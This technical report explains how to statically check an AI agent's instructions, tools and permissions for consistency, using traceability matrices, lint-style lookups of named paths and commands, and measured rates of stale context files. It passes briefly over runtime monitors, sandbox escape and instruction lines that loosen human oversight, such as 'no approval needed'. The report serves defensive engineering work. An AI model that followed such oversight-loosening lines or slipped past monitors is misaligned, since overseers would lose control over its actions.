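# Checking an AI agent's instructions against its tools, permissions and environment before it runs

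## What the check compares, and where the idea comes from

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as programs, databases or email. People guide it with text, including standing instructions from its developers, notes in a project's folders, an organisation's rules and descriptions of the tools. Much of this text relies on details of the agent's working environment, such as which folder a file is in, which command runs the tests or whether a tool can look up an order. The text goes out of date when files move, programmers rename tools, or an administrator forgets to withdraw a permission granted for one job.

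Comparing an agent's instructions with its actual files, tools and permissions can reveal many of these errors before the agent starts. A comparison made without running the agent is a static check. Here, "instructions" means all the text meant to steer the agent, and "environment" means the files, commands, tools, data, network and permissions that the agent acts on and through.

### How an agent is put together

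A language model on its own only produces text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that connects the model to the world. The harness runs in a loop, sending the model a prompt, carrying out the action the model requests and returning the result. The harness of Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, a command line, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools.

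The system prompt is the block of standing instructions that the harness sends with every request. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the complete 33-line system prompt of a small research agent called Ark. Commercial prompts are longer. *Arbiter* (2026) counts 245 lines for Google's Gemini CLI, 298 for OpenAI's Codex CLI and 1,490 for Claude Code. Functions in Gemini CLI assemble its prompt at run time, and switches control which sections are included, so the *Arbiter* researchers had to write their own renderer to get the full text. They turned every switch on, which gives the longest prompt but not necessarily one that any user receives. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) similarly sorts the sections that apply and joins them to a block of data collected from the environment.

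Coding agents also load context files, which are text files in the project such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code joins every CLAUDE.md from the working directory and the directories above it. It adds files from subdirectories only when the model opens something there. By default, it reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or private CLAUDE.local.md at or above the working directory, so a developer who creates a CLAUDE.local.md for personal notes stops it from reading the project's shared AGENTS.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of context files, found 2,388 repositories with both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Most link or import one into the other, but 262 keep separate files that don't mention each other, so two brands of agent working on the same code may start from different rules.

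Outside programming, the most important text is often a policy document, which sets out the organisation's rules that the agent must follow, such as an airline's refund rules.

Each tool also adds its own text. The example weather tool in Anthropic's *Define tools* has a name, a one-sentence description and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the tool's arguments and their types. The schema requires a location and restricts the temperature unit to Celsius or Fahrenheit. Anthropic's interface combines the tool definitions with the developer's system prompt to build a new system prompt. Tools may also come from outside the project through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets servers offer tools for a model to discover and call.

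The last item is permissions, meaning what the system lets the agent do regardless of its instructions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes them in layers, with personal settings, project settings and organisation-wide rules that no project can override. Unlike instructions, permissions are enforced. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, describe a research agent that is instructed to prefer primary sources, though nothing enforces this. By contrast, its sandbox blocks access to everything except certain web domains and one project folder, and its permission rules stop it from submitting a form until the user approves. The sandbox and the permission rules can fail separately. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still destroy the files in its own workspace, and no approval rule will contain a process that has escaped the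 sandbox.

Nobody can open one file and read what an agent is set up to do. Its "program", as Barke and Murali (2026) describe it in *Agents as Software*, is scattered across prompts, tools, memories, policies and workflow code. Barbaste and colleagues compared releases of the same coding agents one quarter apart and saw rules of behaviour move from prompt prose into configuration. Such a move can easily leave an old copy of the rule in the prompt.

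### Five questions and four sources of failure

Consistency, for the purposes of a static check, comes down to five questions.

- Does the named thing exist? A context file directs the agent to run `npm test` before each commit, and the project has no test script.
- Do the instructions agree with each other? A developer's personal file asks for tabs and the project's file asks for two-space indentation.
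- Does the tool match its description? The description of a payment tool mentions only a transfer, and the code also sends the account details to an outside server.
- Can the agent carry out the policy with these tools? The rules allow a refund only once the item is back, and no tool reports whether it is back.
- Do the permissions fit the task? An agent that summarises web pages can submit forms without anyone's approval.

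Claude Code already has a built-in audit that does part of this check. On request, the model searches its own instruction files for references to missing files or commands and for files that contradict each other. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting rules, so contradictions are worth finding.

The questions about tools and permissions are harder because a tool's schema answers so few of them. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (Marron, 2026) starts with a payment tool whose three typed arguments are an amount, a payer and a payee. A call can match those types and still empty the account. Marron first adds bounds on the amount, then a limit set by the user and a list of the resources the tool may touch, and finally a condition that anything above the limit needs a recorded approval. Marron notes that even the final version would allow a double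 payment. Most of what a reviewer needs to compare consists of conditions like these, which exist only in prose or in the tool's code unless someone has written them down in a form like Marron's.

A mismatch is also only one of the ways an agent can go wrong. Suppose an agent refunds an order that the customer never sent back. The instructions may be wrong because whoever wrote the policy left out the condition that the item must be returned first. The environment may be wrong because the warehouse database marks every parcel as received. There may be a mismatch, where the policy is right and every tool works as designed, but no tool reports returns. Or the instructions, tools and environment may all be correct and fit together, and the model issues the refund anyway.

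Static checks can address all of these except a model that doesn't follow its instructions. They catch only some wrong instructions, because a check needs something to compare the text with, such as a second document, the tools or the person who owns the policy. An agent whose documents all repeat the same mistake will pass. Anthropic's documentation describes context files as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends keeping each one under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably. A program can count the lines, but the model may still not follow a file that is short enough. To block an action whatever the model decides, Anthropic points developers to a hook, which is code that runs before the tool does.

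### Static and dynamic analysis

Barke and Murali distinguish static analysis, which examines what exists before the agent starts, from dynamic analysis, which follows the run. Dynamic analysis usually uses a runtime monitor, a program that watches the agent's actions as they happen and can warn about them or block them. Below is a lightly condensed version of Barke and Murali's table of techniques.

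| Phase | Technique | What it inspects | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Prompt testing and analysis | Prompt text | Whether the prompt makes clear when to call tools, stop, escalate or ask for confirmation |
| Static | Tool contract validation | Tool schemas | Whether preconditions, effects and required evidence are explicit, and high-impact actions guarded |
| Static | Cross-artifact consistency | Prompt, tools and policy together | Whether parts that are safe alone combine into something unsafe |
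| Static | Information-flow analysis | Flow of data across the parts | Whether untrusted information can influence a sensitive action without validation |
| Static | Abstract interpretation | A simplified model of the agent's possible states | Whether an unsafe action is reachable before its evidence, authorisation or confirmation |
| Dynamic | Runtime state tracking | The run so far | Which facts, permissions and obligations it has established |
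| Dynamic | Evidence-grounded checking | A proposed tool call against the evidence | Whether observed facts justify the call |
| Dynamic | Temporal guard checking | The order of events | Whether required steps came first, such as authenticate, validate, confirm |
| Dynamic | Global invariant checking | The whole run | Whether the actions together respect budgets, authorisation and limits on information |

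The worked example is a refund. Before the run, an analyst checks whether a call to the refund tool would have the right form, with a valid tool name and a positive amount no larger than the order total. The analyst then checks where the arguments come from, because an order number should come from the user or an earlier lookup rather than be invented by the model. Finally, the analyst checks whether any path through the workflow lets the agent issue a refund before something has confirmed that the item was returned. This last check deliberately covers more states than a real run would visit, so a warning means only that the setup permits a bad run.

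During the run, the monitor has actual facts to check. In Barke and Murali's example, the agent tries to refund $127 on an order whose return status is "not shipped". The monitor blocks the call, and the agent goes back to ask for confirmation of the return.

Some rules can be checked either before a script runs or while it is running. Marron imagines a script in which a language model reads a message, works out half of a restaurant bill and transfers that amount. A symbolic analysis can show beforehand that the amount might exceed the user's limit. A runtime check catches a transfer that does exceed the limit, but by then earlier steps may already have done something irreversible.

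*Agents as Software* is a research agenda and does not measure how well any of these techniques perform. Its account of what to inspect is still useful, and the row on cross-artifact consistency comes closest to the check this report covers.

### Three older practices

Software engineers have compared descriptions with systems for decades. The oldest relevant practice is requirements traceability, the ability to follow a requirement from its origin to whatever implements it, and back again. In *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) drew on empirical work with more than 100 practitioners and distinguished between tracing a requirement before it enters the written specification and tracing it afterward. Most of the problems blamed on poor traceability came from the period before requirements entered the specification.

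The linking carries over directly, usually as a table with a row for each instruction. The finding probably carries over too. When a rule in a context file conflicts with a tool, a reviewer who cannot learn who wrote the rule, or why, cannot tell which of the two to correct. The idea of an implementation does not carry over. In ordinary software, a tester can point to the code that carries out each requirement, but an instruction such as "be cautious with large refunds" may have no code behind it, only a model that reads it.

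Linting is closer in technique. A linter reads code or text and reports likely mistakes without running anything. The name comes from *Lint, a C Program Checker* (Johnson, 1978), written at Bell Laboratories. Lint read several source files and library descriptions together. Each time a name shared between them appeared, it wrote a line recording the location, the type, and whether the name was being defined or used. It then sorted the lines by name and compared them. A check for missing files and tools can work in much the same way.

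Johnson acknowledged that some facts about a program can't be discovered without running it, so lint relied on compromises. He warned that if too few messages point to real bugs, the messages "lose their credibility" and bury the important ones. That warning also applies to checking agents. One of lint's compromises was to assume that a function nobody mentions is never called. This assumption was safe for lint but isn't for agents, because a model can call any tool on its list, whether or not an instruction mentions it. A reviewer who follows up only the tools named in the prompt will therefore miss some of what the agent can do.

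The best evidence that early checking is worthwhile comes from the third practice, configuration validation. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, studied settings that are wrong from the start but do no harm until the system needs them. In one case, a setting in Squid, a widely used web proxy, pointed to a program that didn't exist. Squid used the setting only when rotating its logs, so the error surfaced after days of normal service. It caused more than seven hours of downtime and took 48 hours to diagnose. At one large storage company, such latent errors made up 47.6% of all configuration issues but 75% of the severe ones. A stale path in a rarely used section of an agent's instructions can likewise go unnoticed until the agent needs it.

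Squid's developers responded with a start-up test that the path exists. Xu and colleagues note that this test still misses a file of the wrong type or with the wrong permissions. Their tool, PCHECK, finds the code that will later use each setting and runs a harmless imitation of that code at start-up. It caught more than 75% of 58 real errors. It can also repeat its checks periodically, because someone may delete a file after the first check has passed. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, object that validation techniques look only at the values of settings, and so miss changes that expose a fault in the code or break a constraint nobody recorded.

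PCHECK works because ordinary code uses the setting, and a program can extract and imitate that code. An agent's instructions go to a language model, and no one can extract from it the lines that will act on a given sentence. The main difference from all three traditions is that one side of the comparison is now ordinary language. A program can still look up the exact parts, such as a path, a command or the name of a tool. But whether "once the customer has returned the item" corresponds to a field called `return_status` is a matter of interpretation, and that judgement is increasingly left to another language model. Barke and Murali describe such judgements as "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust".

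## Listing the instructions and tracing each to the environment

The first procedure makes an inventory of the instructions and turns it into a traceability matrix, a table that links each instruction to whatever carries it out, limits it or tests it. The later checks work from this table. The reviewer takes five steps:

1. Collect every text and setting that reaches the agent, including anything that program code adds at start-up.
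2. Record which text or setting overrides which.
3. Split the text into single statements, keeping a note of where each one stood.
4. Label each statement as a duty, a prohibition, a permission or a fact.
5. Link each statement to the tool, argument, file, permission or monitor that it concerns.

### Collecting the text and settings

An agent receives more than the files in a project folder. Developers who built their own agent can log the request just before the harness sends it. They should log the whole request because some instructions are outside the system prompt. According to Anthropic, for instance, Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. If switches in the code control which sections appear, as in Gemini CLI, the reviewer needs one log for each combination of switch settings that users run.

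Some of the text given to a commercial agent is not available to inspect. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's system prompt, and even a published prompt may leave a lot out. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) studied 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed. For five Claude models, they had both the official prompt and a leaked version. The official prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the extra text was about tools. They could not verify the leaked copies, but the gap is large enough to justify listing "unseen vendor text" as a separate item in the inventory.

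For the text that users can see, Claude Code's `/memory` command lists the context and rule files loaded in the current session. The InstructionsLoaded hook logs when and why each file loads, which is more useful than a single listing because some files load only partway through a session. Claude Code strips most HTML comments from context files before the agent receives them. The agent also saves its own notes on build commands and past corrections to a folder on the developer's machine, and each new session loads up to the first 200 lines of the index to those notes. Two developers with identical copies of a project can therefore be running agents with different instructions.

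Settings override one another in a fixed order. In Claude Code, an organisation's managed settings come first, then settings given on the command line, then a developer's personal settings for the project, the team's shared project settings, and finally the developer's general settings. Anthropic lists several exceptions that a reviewer could easily miss:

- Lists usually merge. When a developer answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approval in a personal list, which adds to the team's list of allowed commands and does not replace it.
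- For a few security settings, a stricter value lower down beats the organisation's value.
- Environment variables follow no general rule. `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` beats the model named in any settings file, while `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_MODEL` applies only if no file names one.

The `/status` command shows which settings files loaded but not which file supplied each value. The reviewer has to work that out, and should record each final value and the file it came from.

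Context files do not override one another, so if two of them disagree, both rules belong in the inventory. Claude Code puts the most specific file last, but the earlier files still apply.

### Splitting the text without losing scope

A whole paragraph is too large a unit for listing instructions. Patsakis and colleagues gave each paragraph of a prompt one category, so a safety rule in the middle of a paragraph about tools counted as text about tools. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, treated each sentence, bullet point, table cell or line of code as a separate unit. They were looking for lines that loosen or tighten human oversight in skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them.

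Splitting instructions into small units can remove their scope, meaning the part of the project or the circumstances in which they apply, because writers often put the scope in a heading and don't repeat it. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of a file with the heading "Backend", the subheading "Testing", and the line "Use pytest", which refers to a program for running Python tests. Taken alone, the line seems to require pytest for the whole project, including the front end. A heading can even reverse the meaning of a line. Sanko and Tian constructed an example in which "Push without confirmation" lets the agent push without asking when it appears under "Workflow", but requires the agent to ask first when it appears under "Never".

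ContextCov, Sharma's tool for turning context files into executable checks, restores each instruction's scope by treating the file as a tree, with headings as branches and paragraphs, list items and code blocks as leaves. It records the headings above each leaf, so "Use pytest" gets the path Backend, Testing. A language model then combines the leaf and its path into a self-contained statement: "For backend testing, use the pytest framework for all unit and integration tests."

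That sentence has the right scope, but it adds a reference to unit or integration tests that was not in the original line. Rewriting can also drop details. Visual Studio Code's context file forbids using `npm run compile` "to compile TypeScript files", but Sharma's sample record bans the command for any purpose. The reviewer should therefore keep the exact original wording next to the rewritten version, along with the source file and the heading path. ContextCov also computes an identifier for each statement from its path and text, so editing one section leaves the identifiers in other sections unchanged. Renaming a heading changes the identifier of every line below it, which is useful because the scope of those lines may have changed too.

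A rule may apply only in automated test runs, or only after the user has agreed, and the words that limit it may be in the previous sentence rather than in the heading. Sanko and Tian therefore read each unit together with its heading and its immediate neighbours. Even so, two coders working independently hardly agreed at first on when a loosening line applied. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.17. It later reached 0.85 with clearer rules for the coders.

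Some lines are ambiguous in any context. "Use pnpm" might rule out only npm, the JavaScript package installer that pnpm most often replaces, or it might also rule out yarn and bun. ContextCov takes the strictest reading and applies it to the whole project, and Sharma accepts the resulting false alarms. That may suit a program that must decide immediately whether to block a command. For an inventory, marking the line as ambiguous and asking its author is safer, because a strict guess in the table would look just like a rule that somebody wrote.

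### Labelling and linking

The labels for duties, prohibitions and permissions have counterparts in formal policy languages. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a language that separates authorisations, which determine whether an agent may do something, from obligations, which determine what it must do or refrain from doing. The language also separates strict rules from defaults, which allow exceptions, and lets a policy writer state which of two conflicting defaults takes priority. A reviewer should also separate strict rules from defaults, because a check that treats a default such as "Normally refund to the original card" as strict will raise false alarms.

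Instructions that use the word "only" need careful reading. "Refund only after the return has arrived" mainly forbids refunds before that point, though it looks like a permission. It does not oblige the agent to refund every item that comes back.

Facts need a label because they go out of date. "API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`", an example from Anthropic's documentation, becomes false as soon as someone moves the folder. Such lines are among the most useful for a static check, but studies of whether agents obey their instructions tend to leave them out. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026), for example, excluded project descriptions and architecture overviews when it extracted instructions from 621 versions of context files. Mere mentions also count as facts. A table row that explains the option `--yes` describes a program, whereas "run it with `--yes`"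 is an instruction.

Each statement then gets a link to the most specific item available, so a spending limit should point to the `amount` argument and not just to the refund tool. Some clear instructions, such as "Run the linter", have nothing in the files to point to. Voria and colleagues note that the finished files do not show whether the agent ran the linter. Checking this requires a monitor that records the agent's commands, so the instruction should link to that monitor. About a quarter of the explicit and concrete instructions in their collection left no evidence in the files. In the sample they checked by hand, the share was nearly half.

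The list of possible targets must come from the environment, such as the tool schemas and a file listing. If the reviewer copies the targets from the instructions, every target will appear to exist. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into gates on tool calls. Some of the system's candidate rules relied on arguments the tools did not accept, and others referred to tools that did not exist.

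### Extracting by hand, by keyword and with a model

Reading by hand is slow and tired readers become inconsistent, so Voria and colleagues coded only 15 files themselves before giving the rest to a language model. Careful readers also disagree about labels. Sanko and Tian's two coders labelled lines as loosening oversight, tightening it or doing neither. Their agreement was 0.67 in the first independent round and rose to 0.82 after Sanko and Tian clarified the rules. One of the coders was a language model, so these scores don't show how well two people would agree.

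A keyword search is fast and gives the same result every time, but it matches words rather than meaning. Patsakis and colleagues found 4,725 emphatic lines by searching for words such as NEVER and REQUIRED, and they warn that such patterns miss paraphrases and pick up harmless mentions. Sanko and Tian measured both errors on 400 labelled units that an earlier word search had selected. Their keyword list found 82% of the lines that loosened oversight, but only 20% of the lines it flagged did so. They estimate that, in whole files, their word search finds 32% of such lines, with a wide margin of error (14% to 75%). One phrase it missed was "no approval needed".

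On the same 400 units, a language model given Sanko and Tian's written labelling rules had a precision of 71% and a recall of 61%. It raised far fewer false alarms than the keyword list but missed more of the real cases. For the few kinds of rule that a reviewer must not miss, it makes sense to run both and read everything either one finds.

Voria and colleagues report much better figures for an easier task, finding instructions of any kind. On 84 files their model reached 96.3% precision and 99.9% recall, with one recorded miss among 2,114 genuine instructions. The recall figure is probably too high, because one author, who had applied the labelling guide from the start, checked the model's output. Sanko and Tian declined to count agreement as evidence of reliability where a model had proposed the labels first, because a proposal can sway the reviewer. A fairer test would have someone list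 the instructions in a few files before seeing the model's list. Results also depend on the choice of model. The two that Voria and colleagues compared agreed on 74.8% of annotations, and one repeatedly labelled vague statements as instructions.

Sharma tested more of the process, from the instruction text to a working check. The tool, ContextCov, produced 665 segments and 788 checks from 12 context files with 1,498 lines. Human annotators accepted 82.81% of a sample of 384 violations that the checks had reported. The rejected violations could have come from misread instructions or badly written checks, and the figure doesn't measure how many instructions the tool missed. A model wrote the 12 files from the projects' existing documentation, so they may have been tidier than files that people write.

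Extraction prompts usually try to stop the model from inventing rules. AgentPex, the tool in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), makes a separate request for each category of rule. It tells the model to extract only concrete, checkable rules that the text states directly, and to return nothing if there are none. This is sensible for judging an agent's behaviour afterwards, but an inventory also needs to include vague instructions, because they still reach the agent and the reviewer needs to know that nothing supports them.

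The table can grow quickly. Voria and colleagues' model extracted an average of 24 candidate instructions per file, not counting tool descriptions or policies. For small projects, NASA's *SWE-052*, a chapter of its software engineering handbook, suggests tracing the most important requirements in full and the rest more lightly. It warns that this leaves gaps where someone has misjudged a requirement's importance. For an agent, it is reasonable to start with the rows about money, deletion and messages to outsiders.

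### An example: the refund agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent is invented, and later sections return to it. It has five tools:

- `find_customer(email)`
- `get_order(order_id)`
- `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`
- `send_email(to, body)`
- `delete_customer(customer_id)`

The tools reach the shop's records through a database login that has its own permissions. The inventory of instructions has eight entries, the second of which splits into two statements. In the matrix below, "yes" means a statement is linked to a whole tool. Where the link is more specific, the cell gives the name of the argument or permission.

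| Row | Statement | Label | `find_customer` | `get_order` | `issue_refund` | `send_email` | `delete_customer` | Database login | Part with no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow `docs/returns.md` | Duty | | | | | | | The file |
| 2a | Never email customers | Prohibition | | | | `to` | | | |
| 2b | Email a receipt after every refund | Duty | | | yes | yes | | | |
| 3 | `get_order` is read-only | Fact | | yes | | | | | |
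| 4 | Identify the customer before using any tool | Duty | yes | | | | | | |
| 5 | Refund only after the return has arrived | Prohibition | | | yes | | | | Arrival of the return |
| 6 | Never change an order's address | Prohibition | | | | | | Write access | |
| 7 | Refund at most $200 per customer per day | Prohibition | | | `amount` | | | | The customer and the day's total |
| 8 | Be gentle with upset customers | Duty | | | | | | | Everything |

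Row 4 applies to "any tool", but the matrix links it only to `find_customer`, the tool that identifies the customer. Taking the row literally and linking it to all five tools would make every tool appear to have an instruction behind it, including a tool that nobody wants the agent to use. The wording of the statement still records the wider scope.

### Reading the matrix both ways

NASA requires its projects to keep links between requirements and parts of the system that people can follow in both directions. They trace forward from a requirement to look for the part that fulfils it, and backward from a part to look for the requirement that justifies it. One table supports both if it lists each requirement once, with its own identifier, source and full wording. A requirement may link to several parts, and a part to several requirements.

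For the refund agent, forward tracing means reading along the rows. If a row has no link, nothing in the environment supports its instruction. Rows 1 and 8 both lack links, but for different reasons. Row 1 gives an exact file path, but someone has moved the file, so the listing has nothing there. Row 8 is about being gentle, which no tool or permission can make an agent do, so there is no target to look for.

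The last column identifies rows that are only half supported. A hurried reviewer might accept row 5 because it links to the refund tool, but no tool reports whether a return has arrived. Row 7 links to the amount of one refund, but the limit covers a customer's refunds over a whole day, and `issue_refund` does not take a customer as an argument. Row 6 would also be empty if the matrix had columns only for tools. The rule would then look harmless and perhaps unnecessary, because none of the five tools is meant to change an address. The database login column shows that the change is still possible.

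Backward tracing means reading down the columns to find capabilities that no instruction requires. The `delete_customer` column is empty, so no instruction requires or forbids that tool. The only entry in the `get_order` column is the tool's own description, so no instruction requires that tool either. NASA calls such elements "orphans" and asks the project team to discuss whether each one is necessary. If it is, the team adds the missing requirement. A refund agent needs to look up orders, so `get_order` probably lacks an instruction, while `delete_customer` may be unnecessary.

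Someone also has to keep the table current. NASA recommends giving a named person that job and describes manual methods as inefficient and prone to error. For an agent, each new tool needs a new column, and an edited context file may change several rows.

Even an up-to-date matrix shows only that somebody saw a relation between an instruction and a part of the environment, not that the relation holds. NASA's lessons on traceability include the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, where one part of the system used imperial units and another used metric. A table linking the two parts would have looked the same if the units had matched. Row 4 of the refund agent's table has its link, but `find_customer` is itself a tool, so the agent cannot use it to identify anyone without breaking the rule. Row 3 matches one fact to one tool with nothing left over, but the code behind `get_order` also marks each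 order as reviewed whenever the agent looks it up.

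## Checking that named files, commands and tools exist

Row 1 of the refund agent's matrix, "Follow `docs/returns.md`", has no link because the file listing contains no such path. A program can find gaps like this by looking up every name in the instructions, which takes little compute and doesn't need a language model. It is harder to decide which names are meant to refer to something in the project.

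### How the lookup works

The check has four steps:

1. Extract every path, command and tool name from the instructions, noting the file and line.
2. Discard names that make no claim about the project, such as placeholders, examples and build outputs.
3. Look up each remaining name: a path in the file tree, a command in the build files, a tool in the list that the harness sends to the model.
4. Report the names that are missing.

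Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, wrote a program of this kind to check paths in context files. It picks up text formatted as code if the text contains a slash and either ends in one, has a common file extension or starts with one of the project's top-level folders. It also reads folder diagrams and rebuilds full paths from the indentation. It then drops web addresses, absolute paths, package names, wildcards, placeholders such as `{name}`, common build folders and anything the project keeps out of version control. The program would miss some paths, such as a bare `returns.md`, which has no slash.

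The lookup accepts `src/main.py` if the project contains `packages/app/src/main.py`, because a context file may describe only one package of a larger project. This leniency seems to cause few errors, since 99 of the 100 accepted paths that Ghimire and Damian reviewed were correct.

Commands need more interpretation. agentslint, an open-source checker released in July 2026, reads every AGENTS.md file in a project. For `npm run verify`, it looks for a script named `verify` in the `package.json` file that applies to that folder. For `make test`, it looks for a target named `test` in the Makefile. If two Makefiles could apply, it prints a warning instead of an error. It never runs the commands because it treats the project's contents as untrusted. It therefore can't detect a command that exists but fails.

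How agentslint checks a name depends on the wording around it. If the instructions forbid a tool, the project doesn't have to declare it, and if they tell the agent to create a file, only its parent folder has to be valid. agentslint takes its file list from Git, so the list leaves out files that exist only on one developer's machine.

Another open-source checker, agnix, has 454 rules for agents' configuration files, including skills, hooks and MCP settings. One of them, agent-sh's *CC-AG-009*, checks tool names. Its example is a tool list containing `Read`, which Claude Code has, and `MakeFile`, which it doesn't. For an agent with its own tools, such as the refund agent, a reviewer would check the names against the tool schemas instead.

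For row 1, the lookup finds no file at `docs/returns.md`. The reviewer searches for a file of the same name, finds `policies/returns.md`, confirms from the version history that someone moved it there, and corrects the line. If the shop had kept an old copy at `archive/docs/returns.md`, a lenient lookup would have accepted `docs/returns.md`. The reviewer also needs to find out how the document reaches the agent, because none of the agent's five tools opens files. If the harness loads the document at start-up, the harness configuration may also contain the old path.

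### How many missing paths are real errors

Ghimire and Damian ran their program on the context files and READMEs (introductory files written for people) of 3,346 open-source projects. They then drew a random sample of the missing paths and checked by hand whether the text presented each one as an existing part of the project.

| | Context files | READMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Path claims checked | 41,090 | 1,857 |
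| Missing | 2,182 (5.3%) | 226 (12.2%) |
| Missing claims reviewed | 180 | 120 |
| Real errors among those reviewed | 76 (42%) | 35 (29%) |
| Estimated share of all claims that are wrong | 2.2% | 3.5% |

The last row is the missing rate multiplied by the share of real errors. For context files, 5.3% × 42% is about 2.2% (95% interval 1.9% to 2.6%), or roughly 920 wrong paths among the 41,090. The other 104 reviewed paths were false alarms. Of these, 53 did not refer to the repository, 20 were placeholders or examples, 18 came from parsing mistakes, and 13 were generated or ignored files.

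The raw counts exaggerate the number of errors, more so for some documents than for others. READMEs often show paths in the reader's own project, which the program can't find but which aren't mistakes. The missing rate for READMEs is more than twice that for context files, but the gap is much smaller after the correction, and Ghimire and Damian treat the two kinds of document as similar. The 42% is also specific to this program, which they designed to pick up too much rather than too little. Anyone using a different checker would need to review a sample of its findings before applying the same correction.

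Version history can help sort the findings by how likely they are to be real errors. Of the missing paths in context files, 445 existed when someone wrote the claim but later disappeared, and 30 of the 32 reviewed were real errors. The other 1,737 never existed while the claim was in the file, and only 31% of those reviewed were real errors. A checker could reasonably report the first group as errors and the second as warnings. It shouldn't drop the second group, because by Ghimire and Damian's estimate it contains 56% of all the real errors. Some of those paths had the wrong capitalisation, such as `skill.md` for `SKILL.md`, and others described a layout that nobody ever built.

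Ghimire and Damian also tracked 44,732 initially correct claims for a median of 1.7 months each, and 1,151 of them (2.6%) went stale. Developers or their agents corrected or removed 706 of these (61%), mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The other 445 had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. People seem to fix a stale path when they move the code or not at all, so the best times to run the lookup are when a commit moves or deletes files and when someone edits the context file.

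### Rates per claim and rates per repository

*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with stale references in 23.0% of 356 randomly chosen repositories. "Context rot" is their term for the gradual divergence between a project's context files and the project itself.

DOCER checks READMEs and wikis for outdated references to code. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) introduced it and found that most of the more than 3,000 projects studied had contained an outdated reference at some point. A later version, described in *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023), comments on proposed code changes that would leave a reference outdated, and developers can add false alarms to an exclude list.

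DOCER extracts the names of functions, files and other code elements, then looks for each one in the code as it was when developers added the context file and in the current code. A name is stale if it appears only in the earlier version. Treude and Baltes found 18,048 names that existed in the earlier version, of which 230 (1.27%) were stale. The stale names were in 82 repositories, or 23.0% of the sample.

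Both percentages describe the same 230 stale references. A repository counts as affected if it has at least one, and the average repository in the sample had about 51 references that could go stale. If each had an independent 1.27% chance of being stale, about 48% of repositories with 51 references would be affected. The actual figure is lower, probably in part because stale references cluster, with 20 of them in one repository. Ghimire and Damian's raw results have the same gap, with 5.3% of claims missing but 28% of projects missing at least one. The rate per claim is the better guide to how far to trust any one line, since the rate per repository indicates how many projects need some attention.

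False alarms affect the two rates differently. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the references flagged as stale and judged 32 (64%) to be genuine, which would lower the rate per reference to about 0.8%. The 23.0% can't be scaled down the same way, because a repository with several flagged references still counts if any one of them is genuine. DOCER misses references that were wrong from the start, because it discards names that appear in neither version of the code. It also misses references that developers added in later edits and that then went stale. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that the check is feasible and not as a precise measure of how common the problem is.

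### Rules about which code may import which

Context files also contain rules about the structure of the code, such as a ban on code that runs in the browser importing server code (loading it from another file or library). Ghimire and Damian call these dependency rules. Checking one requires examining every import statement in the folders it names, as well as confirming that the folders exist.

Ghimire and Damian found 1,645 candidate sentences with a keyword search. They then used Claude Opus 5.5 to identify the dependency rules among them and rewrite each rule in a structured form that lists the folders it covers, any exemptions and the forbidden imports. The model had each project's folder list, so it could map a phrase such as "the GUI" to a real folder. Ghimire reviewed every structured rule.

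Only 357 of the sentences were dependency rules, and a program could check only 176 of those. Many of the others referred to parts of the system that don't correspond to any folder. Some sentences contained several rules, so after splitting them and removing duplicates, Ghimire and Damian had 184 rules from 115 projects.

An ordinary program then compared each rule with the import statements in the code from when someone wrote the rule. It flagged 51 rules as already broken, and Ghimire confirmed 33 of these, or 18% of the 184 rules. In 15 of the other 18 cases, the structured version did not match the original sentence or left out an exception. Of 40 rules the program had passed, 5 were also broken, so the true share is probably higher than 18%.

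In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, every import that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file. Somebody wrote a rule that the existing code already broke, so the usual explanation, that a sound design decayed over time, doesn't fit these cases.

When existing code breaks a rule in the instructions, whether the rule is a mistake depends on what its author meant. One project told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because the team was removing it. The code had 132 imports that broke the rule when the rule was written and 74 at the end of the study. The rule didn't describe the existing code accurately, but it was the right guidance for new code, and the team was making progress. Another project banned a standard Go package, `encoding/json`, from its business code, and 107 imports broke the rule at both dates. The counts alone don't show whether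 that team was migrating slowly, had given up or had never checked.

A broken rule may still be useful. Ghimire and Damian examined 7,480 later commits that touched code covered by the 184 rules, and confirmed new violations in only 14. Five of the 14 were among the 1,728 commits that showed signs of a coding agent, too few to tell whether agents break such rules more often than people do.

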